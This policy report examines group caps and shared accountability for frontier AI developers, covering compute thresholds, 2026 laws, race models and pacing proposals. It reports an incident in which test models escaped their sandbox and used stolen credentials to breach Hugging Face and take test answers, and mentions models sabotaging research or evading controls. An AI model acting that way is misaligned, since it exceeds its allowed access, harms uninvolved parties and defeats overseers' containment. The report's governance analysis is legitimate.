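# Group caps and shared accountability for frontier AI developers

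## What does it mean to cap a group of AI developers instead of each one?

A group cap is a binding limit on what several organisations may do in total. Governments have put such limits on fish catches, health budgets, factory emissions and nuclear arsenals, and people inside and outside the AI industry now ask whether something similar could hold back the most advanced AI. Frontier developers are the few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. An individual limit would bind each developer regardless of what the others do, while a group cap would bind their combined total. Someone would then have to decide whether the members are jointly accountable when the group exceeds the cap, or when one of them does harm.

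Many of these ideas depend on compute, the computing work that goes into an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer would need roughly 10,000 such chips running for a year to reach 10^26 FLOP, the figure in California's AI law.

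Developers use compute to train a model and then to run it, which is called inference. Answering one user's question takes far less compute than a training run. But for a widely used system, *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, notes that total inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude. A cap on training compute alone could therefore leave most of a company's compute use unrestricted.

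### Four developers, then five

An individual cap might let each of four developers use 10 units of compute a year, while a group cap would let the four share 40. The two rules look the same at first because the legal limit on total compute is 40 units a year under both.

Then a fifth developer enters. Under individual limits it gets its own 10 units, so the possible total rises to 50 without anyone breaking a rule, and a sixth developer would raise it to 60. Under the group cap, the five must share the same 40 units. If they divide them equally, each gets 8 and every existing member loses 2. If the original four keep their 10, the newcomer gets nothing until a member gives up part of its share. Leakage occurs if the newcomer instead stays outside the scheme and uses 10 units anyway, because the real total is then 50 while the official total is still 40.

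Unused room works differently too. If one of the four uses only 6 units, individual limits leave the other 4 idle. A group cap lets another member take them, provided the allocation allows it. The allocation is the rule that divides the cap into shares, and without one it is hard to say who has done wrong. Say the four use 12, 10, 10 and 10. The group is 2 over. The developer that used 12 looks like the culprit, but only if everyone had agreed beforehand that its share was 10. (Some schemes turn the shares into permits that members can sell to one another.)

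A target is a total the group aims for. It is weaker than a cap because there is no automatic penalty for missing it. If the group's total reaches 42, nothing happens unless someone chooses to act.

### Who is in, what counts and who answers

Any group cap has to specify which developers it covers. A consortium binds only the companies that sign. A legislature can bind every developer in its territory, including those founded later, but has much less power over developers abroad. A bloc of states covers more territory, but each government must then impose the limit on its own companies.

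A group cap also has to specify what it limits. Money is familiar to auditors, but a dollar buys more computing every year. Compute is easier to tie to the models themselves, but what a unit of it can achieve also changes over time. *The role of compute thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the training compute budget about every nine months. At that rate, a cap of 40 units would allow after nine months what had required 80 units at the start. An inspector can physically check chips and electric power, but the amounts do not show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers.

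Capability and estimated risk are closer than compute to what people worry about. Heim and Koessler agree that they are better guides to danger, but much harder to measure. Capability also doesn't add up across developers, which is a problem for a group cap. Two developers with middling models do not together have one excellent model. A cap on capability therefore tends to become a limit on the best model any developer may have, which is an individual cap.

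The risks from separate developers roughly add up. If each of four developers runs an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 3.9%. A fifth developer with the same risk raises it to 4.9%. Each of the original four could truthfully report that its own risk had not changed, while everyone else's exposure grew by about a quarter. This is perhaps the clearest argument for considering total risk. But nobody can measure each developer's risk, and it is doubtful that the risks are independent if the companies all rely on the same safety methods.

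Even compute needs counting rules designed for a group total. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute that developers leave out discarded versions of a model. That makes sense for judging how capable the finished model is, but the discarded versions also used compute, so leaving them out could substantially understate a group's total. Heim and Koessler would count only the large initial training run, while the European and Californian laws also count the fine-tuning that follows. Four developers that share one total would have to use the same counting rules.

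The last question is who answers for a breach. It could be the member that exceeded its share, every member through a joint penalty, or the government that promised to make its companies comply. Compensation for victims is a separate matter, because a developer can stay within its share and still hurt someone.

### What the present laws do

The frontier AI laws now in force contain no group cap. They set a compute threshold, and a developer that crosses it takes on duties but may continue to use more compute.

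The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training uses more than 10^25 operations. According to Heim and Koessler, the provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft or attack. Each provider has these duties for its own models. The Act does not limit how many models may exceed the threshold or how much compute they may use in total.

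California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The statute, reproduced in the legal archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it finds an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

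The threshold applies to one model at a time. A company could train ten separate models at 9 × 10^25 operations each, nine times the threshold in total, and never become a frontier developer under the Act. The legislators wrote in their findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but they placed the duties on each company individually.

SB 53 does not impose an individual limit either. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. To create a group cap, lawmakers would have to go beyond disclosure and set a limit, and apply it to the group instead of to each company. They have so far done neither.

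Other American laws follow the same pattern. New York and Illinois have passed statutes that rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a survey by the American Enterprise Institute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) says that SB 53 inspired both statutes and presents SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. The FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would also cover developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. In late November, one of its sponsors was still rewriting how it would affect state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

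California itself may go further. Its recommendations, published on 18 November 2026 and still only proposals, cover safety and security standards, continuing oversight of developers, and emergency powers (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

### Why the question became practical in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had reduced the models' tendency to refuse such work and placed them in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a program for fetching software packages. OpenAI (2026) reported on 21 July that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that program and used it to reach the open internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and other previously unknown flaws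 to break in and take the answers from its production database.

Hugging Face had already caught the intruder. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, describes an autonomous attacker and more than 17,000 logged events, but the company did not yet know whose models were responsible. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a technical report that OpenAI released in August showed that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

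The breach bears more directly on accountability than on the case for a cap, because the damage fell on a business that had no part in the test. The immediate failure was in OpenAI's own containment, and a limit on training compute would have prevented it only by keeping OpenAI from training such capable models. OpenAI tightened its controls afterwards "at the cost of research velocity", a slowdown its rivals did not have to share. SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. Three of the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls, and it is arguable whether the breach fits that description.

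A week after OpenAI's disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the rate at which frontier capabilities improve. The signatories wrote that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* (2026), and Simon Willison counted 1,324 a few days later.

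Who signed the letter matters more than how many did. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. Only a small share of staff signed. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), by the blogger thezvi (Zvi Mowshowitz), reproduces a tally by Andrew Trask that uses LinkedIn headcounts to put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

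The letter does not mention a cap. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), experts say the companies want a neutral party to verify any slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules at the same time. Equal limits on each company would meet that demand as well as one shared total would. Others, including Amodei and the AI Futures forecasters, proposed more specific plans. The letter does show that many people who build these systems think no single company can set the pace of the whole field.

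### Five tests for borrowed schemes

Most experience with group caps comes from fisheries, health systems, sports leagues, nuclear operators, carbon markets and arms treaties. A rule that worked in one of these settings might not work for AI, and five tests help to judge whether it would.

1. Can anyone measure the quantity? Compute does fairly well here, because the firms that supply it can check how much a developer used without learning its secrets. Precision matters more for a cap than for a threshold, though. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that shift the count by less than 5%. On a total of 40 units that is up to 2 units, a fifth of one developer's share.

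2. Is membership closed? A cap holds the total down only if newcomers cannot simply work outside it. AI looks weak on this test. When the safety filters of commercial models blocked Hugging Face from analysing the attack on its own systems, its staff turned to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. And thezvi noticed that one frontier developer, xAI, was conspicuously missing from the letter.

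3. Does someone outside the group hold an effective sanction? Members that police one another may prefer to forgive one another. The US government has shown that it can stop a frontier developer when it wants to: Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

4. Are the members direct rivals? Companies that sell similar products to the same customers can gain when a competitor has to slow down, and they have reason to suspect each other's motives. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the pacing letter, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, complained that the rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", as The Next Web reported.

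5. Can the harm be repaired? Hugging Face rebuilt its machines and replaced its credentials, and money can settle a loss of that kind. SB 53 reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. A penalty after the event cannot bring anyone back, so a scheme that relies on punishing breaches once they have happened is much less reassuring there than it is for overfishing, where the stock may recover.

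## How does a shared cap change what each developer wants to do?

The pacing letter describes a pressure that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called a classic prisoner's dilemma: everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down together, but a company that slows down alone falls behind. Whether a group cap would resolve this dilemma depends on what each company gains by keeping to the cap and by breaking it. A simple economic model can quantify both.

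### A race for $100 billion

In a Tullock contest, which economists use to study races and lobbying, several competitors spend money to win one prize. Each competitor's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending, and the losers don't get their money back.

Here is an invented example. Four identical developers compete for a prize of $100 billion, perhaps the profit from being first with some very valuable system. Call one developer's spending x and the combined spending of its three rivals R, both in billions of dollars. Its expected profit is

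100 × x / (x + R) − x

Each extra dollar the developer spends raises its expected winnings by about 100 × R / (x + R)² dollars. The developer gains from spending more until that amount falls to one dollar, so it stops where (x + R)² = 100 × R.

Since the four developers are identical, R is 3x. The condition becomes 16x² = 300x, so x is 18.75. Each developer spends $18.75 billion, has a one in four chance of winning $100 billion, and expects a profit of $25 billion − $18.75 billion = $6.25 billion. Together they spend $75 billion.

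Suppose a group cap limits total spending to $40 billion and the four developers split it equally, so each spends $10 billion. Each still has a one in four chance of winning, so each expects to gain 25 − 10 = $15 billion. Most of the money in the uncapped race went on cancelling out what the others had spent, so the members themselves may want a cap.

Each developer also has a reason to break the cap. If a developer knows its three rivals will spend $10 billion each, then R = 30, and its most profitable spending level x satisfies (x + 30)² = 3,000. Total spending is then about $54.8 billion, of which the developer spends about $24.8 billion. Its chance of winning rises to 45% and its expected profit to about $20.5 billion, about $5.5 billion more than if it had complied. Expected profit for each of the three compliant developers falls from $15 billion to about $8.3 billion.

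A fine would therefore have to cost the cheat more than $5.5 billion on average. If inspectors catch only half of all breaches, that means a fine of at least $11 billion. (Making the honest members share the fine would change their incentives too.)

If the same race takes place every year, developers might keep to the agreement without outside enforcement. A developer that cheats gains $5.5 billion once, but if the agreement then collapses, it loses $8.75 billion in every later year. The threat of collapse doesn't deter cheating if developers expect the first winner to stay ahead for good, because there would be no later races. An agreement would probably be weakest when developers think one of them will soon gain a permanent lead.

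An outsider does disproportionate damage. If the four keep to their $40 billion cap and a fifth developer stays out of the scheme, the outsider's best choice is to spend about $23.2 billion. That gives it a 37% chance of winning, against 16% for each member, and an expected profit of $13.5 billion, against $5.8 billion for each member. The cap is still worth having, because each member would expect only $4 billion in an uncapped race among five. But the most likely winner is now the developer outside the cap. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was thinking of an outsider when he said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported.

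### What the contest leaves out

The example leaves out customers. It treats the $35 billion that the cap saves as pure waste, but real research spending also produces better and cheaper models. Someone wins the $100 billion even if the four developers spend a dollar each, so the cap that maximises their profits is close to zero. That is a good reason not to let the members set the cap by themselves. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists output restrictions among the antitrust concerns that cooperation may raise.

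The developers' payoffs also leave out harm to outsiders. If every $1 billion of spending exposed the public to $500 million of expected damage, no developer would change its plans, because none would pay for the damage. The public would bear an expected $37.5 billion of damage in the uncapped race and $20 billion under the cap.

Real developers are also unequal, which makes an equal split hard to agree on. The allocation can therefore decide whether a cap has any chance of acceptance. Suppose one of the four gets twice as much out of each dollar as the others. In an uncapped race, it would spend about $24.5 billion, win 57% of the time and expect a profit of $32.7 billion, while each rival would expect only $2 billion. If a $40 billion cap were split equally, at $10 billion each, its chance of winning would fall to 40% and its expected profit to $30 billion, so it would vote against the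 cap. If it could instead spend $12 billion and each rival $9.3 billion, it would expect a profit of $34.2 billion and each rival would expect $8.6 billion, so all four would prefer the cap.

### A total without shares

Suppose the law caps total spending at $40 billion but doesn't divide the cap among developers, who can use it on a first-come, first-served basis. If they are sure to use all of it, an extra $1 billion raises a developer's chance of winning by one fortieth, which is worth $2.5 billion. In the uncapped race, the last billion was worth only about what it cost. Each billion is worth more under the undivided cap because a developer that spends it also prevents a rival from spending it. Developers would have a reason to start their largest training runs in January, even if they weren't ready, because the cap might be used up by the time they finished safety tests.

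Pacific halibut fishermen off Alaska worked under a cap like this until 1995. Managers limited the fleet's total catch but gave no boat a share of it. As the fleet added boats and gear, it reached the limit sooner, and managers shortened the season. According to the Alaska Commercial Fisheries Entry Commission, a state agency, halibut fishing in some areas shrank to a few "derby-like" openings a year, which could be dangerous for small boats in bad weather. Knapp's *Initial Effects of the Alaska Halibut IFQ Program* describes a fleet that took its quota in two or three 24-hour openings. Stricter fishing rules only made the race for fish worse, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *United States Alaska Halibut and Sablefish Fixed Gear Individual Fishing Quota Program*.

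In 1995 the federal government gave individual fishermen shares of the annual limit. A fisherman with a share can land his pounds of halibut in April or in October, and nobody else can take them first. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Halibut Sablefish IFQ Program Review* (2016) compares the years before and after using an index that divides the number of days on which fishing took place by the largest number of days that could have been open. For halibut, the index averaged 0.01 in 1992–1994 and stayed between 0.68 and 0.81 from 1995 to 2014. The season was still long in 2024, running from 15 March to 7 December according to NOAA Fisheries (2024), the federal agency that runs the programme.

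The fleet also stayed within its total catch limit every year from 1995 to 2015. In 1992–1994 it had landed an average of 48.2 million pounds a year, about 2% over the limit of 47.1 million. That overshoot is perhaps unsurprising, since managers can hardly stop a fleet at the right moment when it catches a year's fish in a day or two.

Individual shares ended the race to catch halibut, but they did not settle how high the total catch should be. The fish still became scarcer, and the catch limit fell from 59 million pounds in 2003 to 16 million in 2014. The North Pacific Fishery Management Council reports that biologists have found no direct link between the quotas and the size of the stock. An AI cap could likewise be allocated perfectly among developers and still be set much too high or pointlessly low.

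The shares also gave people something to fight over. The council deliberated for fourteen years before the programme began, according to *Development of the Individual Fishing Quota Program* (Pautzke and Oliver, 1997). If an AI scheme took even a tenth as long, developers would release several models before it began. Knapp found that early trading cut the number of shareholders from about 5,500 to 4,420. Shares also moved out of small coastal communities, so in 2004 the government let 42 of those communities buy quota for their residents. A twenty-year retrospective, *The Pacific Halibut, Hippoglossus stenolepis, and Sablefish, Anoplopoma fimbria, Individual Fishing Quota* (2019), concluded that the programme had produced winners and losers both between and within generations.

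The halibut fishery's rules forbid most boats to land more than 0.5% of the total quota, so that a few owners can't buy up the fishery. A similar limit wouldn't work for AI. With only four or five frontier developers, every member's share would be far above it, and a single sale could leave one company with half the permitted compute.

The charter boats that take tourists fishing had no quotas. From 2003 they had only a "guideline harvest level", which the council's review says was not a hard cap and which this report would call a target. In Area 2C, in southeast Alaska, the charter fleet soon went over its guideline and stayed over from 2007 to 2010 while managers tightened the rules. In 2011 managers limited each angler to one fish a day, no longer than 37 inches, and the charter catch fell to 44% of the guideline. The charter and commercial fleets had fished the same stock for decades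 before they came under one combined limit in 2014, with a percentage for each.

The halibut fishery does better than AI on nearly all of the five tests. Anyone with a scale can measure the catch. Membership is closed among the commercial boats, though the charter fleet exposed a gap. An agency outside the fleet imposes the sanctions. If a fisherman exceeds his quota by up to 10%, the agency takes the excess off his quota for the following year, and it may confiscate anything beyond that. The fishermen are rivals because they sell the same fish, but a boat with a guaranteed share loses little when another boat has a good year, whereas a frontier developer may lose its best customers when a rival does well. An overrun of halibut can also be repaired by reducing the next year's catch. The fishery is good evidence that an undivided total makes people race, but much weaker evidence that individual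 shares would work for AI.

### When safety slows a developer down

In the contest, money is the only way to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can also get ahead by skimping on precautions.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI works as intended with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster.

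A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

The easiest case to solve is the one where no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. Suppose all n teams choose the same safety level s, and one of them lowers its own by a tiny amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk d of disaster. The gain s × e × d/μ equals the cost d/n when

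s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Each additional team lowers s, because a team that is less likely to win has less to lose by taking risks.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
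|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The percentages mean little, since nobody knows the right μ or e for AI, but the direction of each effect is more interesting. Knowing more about the teams' capabilities makes the race more dangerous in this example, which surprised the researchers. When capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows, so it takes little when the second team is close behind. When capabilities are private, a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. Enmity also has a large effect. If it falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance of disaster for four uninformed teams drops from 50% to zero.

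Some of these results depend on the assumptions. More teams can make the race safer when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to win against four others. If enmity and μ are both low, the race can be safer when teams know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own.

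Armstrong and colleagues did not model a cap, but their results suggest that capping only compute could be dangerous. Equal shares of compute would bring the developers' capabilities closer together, so cutting corners on safety would have more effect on who wins. Developers could then spend less but take more risks, unless the cap came with safety rules that members could not trade for speed.

Someone has to check the totals under a group cap, but in this model it can be dangerous to tell every developer how close its rivals are. An inspector could confirm that each member kept to its share without publishing the figures. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements need. They would rather reduce enmity, for instance through joint projects, and encourage teams to merge. Felstead uses their finding on enmity to argue for cooperation between AI companies.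 The finding supports his logic, but their 2013 paper contains no data on how real companies behave.

The most doubtful assumption is that safety work always slows developers down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader replied that teams may have to make their systems safe in some respects before the systems are useful, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Both points seem right. A company can hardly sell an assistant that ignores instructions, so it has a commercial reason to fix that problem, and a regulator could punish the winner for skimping on safety.

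Dario Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can even reward safety. He calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" but describes a "Race to the Top" that works against it. He writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is Amodei's account of his own company, and he offers no figures. It also works only for precautions that recruits or customers can see, so a developer that quietly shortened its internal testing would not lose any of them.

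### Anthropic's promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic came close to admitting that a rival had made it loosen a safety rule when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described the original policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That commitment did not depend on what rivals did.

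Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has an appendix on competitors. It covers the case in which Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could double the pace of AI progress) and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In that case, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

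The appendix also covers the case in which every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. In that case, Anthropic promises to match them, and to delay until it does. Anthropic makes no commitment to delay when a close rival has poor precautions, which is when the race is most dangerous.

The rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* removed a promise to pause, but in April the company clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). The 8 July edition keeps the clause about a significant lead and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover.

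Anthropic blamed a "collective action problem". It argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In the same document, Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen". The policy is therefore evidence that a leading developer expected competitive pressure and planned for it, but it does not prove that this pressure had already forced Anthropic to release something unsafe.

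The company had another reason. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, points out that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because a declaration could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. That would be a fault in the policy even if Anthropic had no competitors.

People who followed the policy closely disagreed about how much had changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the rewrite's main advocate inside Anthropic, says that the company had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. A critic replying on LessWrong called the move from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive". The critic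 has the stronger argument, because a promise that can be changed later is different from one that expires when a rival catches up, and other developers would notice the difference when deciding how far to trust Anthropic.

The new policy looks much like the contest, in which a developer loses by cutting its own spending while its rivals carry on, but gains if all of them cut together. Anthropic likewise wrote that the best way to apply its recommendations to the whole industry would probably be for third parties to govern every relevant frontier developer. Such statements call for some caution, because a developer can make them without acting on them. Axios quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on the "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory audits.

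Anthropic has since slowed down without waiting for its rivals. On 30 November 2026 it said it had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the six-week training delay, and wrote of "costly delays". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company's shares jumped on the news, which suggests investors did not mind, but the shares had been trading for less than two weeks and a single jump is weak evidence.

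This is evidence against the bleakest view of the race, in which no developer can risk stopping even briefly, but it fits the February policy quite well. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports Amodei as saying that only a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind. A developer that is a few months ahead can pause for six weeks and keep its lead, but a year-long pause would be a much harder test.

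## What have the pacing proposals of 2026 asked developers to limit?

Anthropic's six-week delay bound only Anthropic. In the second half of 2026, several people proposed rules that would slow every frontier developer in the United States, but they disagreed on what to slow. As late as November, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". Some proposals would limit how much compute a company may use to improve its models. Others would limit how soon it may put a new model to work, how capable a model may be, or how much danger the company may create. Nearly all would set the same limit for each company but would not limit the industry's total.

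### Four options from the AI Futures Project

About a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed set of options in *How to pace the US frontier*. The paper uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a given capability level arrive in a country, and it assumes that the federal government would enforce the pacing. The group had spent "the better part of a week" on its ideas and called them tentative.

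The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their compute to run existing models for outside customers. That would leave no compute for training, and any chips the customers didn't need would stand idle. Auditing would be fairly easy, since any other use of the chips would be a breach. The group concedes that companies might stock up on training data for later, and that human engineers would keep making models cheaper to run. It sees the pause as a stopgap until the government can introduce a rule that lets training resume.

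One such rule would require each company to use at least, say, 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

The safety research has to be public because most projects mix safety with capabilities, and an auditor who knows less than the company will struggle to tell them apart. If the company must publish its code and results, its rivals benefit from any capabilities research it does with that compute, without using their own. The auditor then only has to check that the company published the work. But a company might keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a safety minimum of about 5%, let researchers appeal to keep some details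 secret, and raise the minimum once the arrangement worked.

A company could also get around the customer minimum by selling computing to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back. To prevent this, companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' activity. Auditors from the government or an independent body would need wide access inside each company to check compliance, although the group thinks whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh enough.

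Instead of these minimums, the government could stop companies from using a new model for AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, and older systems are less useful for this. The rule would slow progress only a little at first, but much more once each generation is far better than the last. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have little reason to object, because on their view a nine-month-old model would do nearly as well as a new one. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. Auditors would have to examine what each model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. The group would like to exempt testing and safety work, but admits that companies might exploit the exemptions.

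The last option is a ceiling on risk. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's work over a given future period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a legal maximum. A company could then gain more freedom to do other work by withdrawing a model that misbehaves or by choosing a safer but less efficient design. Neither step would help it comply with a compute limit.

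In August the group called this its best guess at the ideal system, if someone could run it well. It also noted that the third-party assessments companies already accept have many gaps, and that one by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives no numerical estimate of risk. Companies would press the assessors to call their models safe. A hostile government could use the assessments to punish a company it disliked, and the company would struggle to prove the bias.

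### Three companies at 1% a month

To illustrate the ceiling, the AI Futures Project supposes that AI would need about 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every intellectual task. Assessors put the chance of a takeover along the way at 75%. They think that with a risk ceiling, the United States could reduce that chance to about 40% and still stay ahead of China. The group says this averages roughly 1% a month for three frontier companies.

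It does not say over how many months, but 17 makes the figures agree if the companies' risks are independent. Three companies working for 17 months make 51 company-months, each with a 99% chance of passing safely. The chance of at least one takeover is

1 − 0.99^51 = 40%

The exponent grows with the number of companies:

| Companies | Company-months | Chance of a takeover if each runs a 1% monthly risk | Monthly risk each could run if the total stayed at 40% |
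|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 40.1% | 1.0% |
| 4 | 68 | 49.5% | 0.75% |
| 6 | 102 | 64.1% | 0.5% |

With six companies, the public faces a 64% chance of losing control to AI even when every company obeys the law. A group cap of 40% would require each company to halve its risk.

These numbers are only a rough illustration. Seventeen months is slightly less than the takeoff would last at full speed, even though the policy is meant to slow it down. If the takeoff lasted 30 months, keeping the total risk to 40% would allow each of three companies only about 0.57% a month. If the companies' risks are correlated, each extra company adds less risk than the table suggests.

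Even a 1% risk per month is very high by the standards of other dangerous industries. The AI Futures Project compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. A 1% monthly risk is about 14 in a million per hour, some 14,000 times the aviation limit, and the accident would be much worse.

The compute minimums also don't cap the total compute used for capabilities research. Four developers with 10 units of compute each would have 0.5 units each for that research, or 2 units together. If all four doubled their chips, the total would rise to 4 units with the percentages unchanged. A complete pause does cap it, because the total stays at zero however many companies there are. A total isn't meaningful for the nine-month wait, since adding three companies' waits to get 27 months doesn't measure anything.

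As the group points out, officials cannot easily use a uniform limit against a company they dislike, because every company must obey the same percentage. Under a group cap, whoever allocates the shares gains considerable power over the industry. The group also lists the supply of compute as a possible target, which would come closer to limiting the industry as a whole, but it does not develop the idea.

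### Checking what the chips are doing

By November the group had a more definite plan. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping capabilities research at about 15% of a company's compute and having an independent auditor verify how the company uses the rest. In the paper's example of a company before any slowdown, capabilities research takes 64% of compute.

The company would first log the chip-hours, chip type and purpose of every job on its chips. It would then convert different chips to a common unit and sort the jobs, partly by AI and partly by hand, into work that improves capabilities and work that doesn't. It would publish the resulting percentages after the auditor had checked them. Any work that improves capabilities would count towards the 15%, even if it also helped safety.

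The August plan tried to avoid this distinction by making companies publish their safety research. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define it precisely, but they think the exact boundary matters little as long as companies cannot get large capability gains from the permitted compute. That is probably true of big training runs, but less obviously so of small experiments that lead to a better algorithm.

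Their cap would still apply to each company separately. But the audit would produce most of what a group cap needs, because chip-hours in a common unit, unlike the published percentages, can be added across companies. 15% of a large company's compute may exceed a small company's total.

The same researchers estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They expect this would most likely still not be enough to prevent a takeover, and they would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

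The group also changed its mind about judging each model's risk. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules under which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even accurate judgements about deployment would miss the risk that someone steals a dangerous model, or the recipe for it, before the company deploys anything. He also argues that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe, so auditors under heavy commercial pressure would make unprincipled judgements and companies would continue with their approval.

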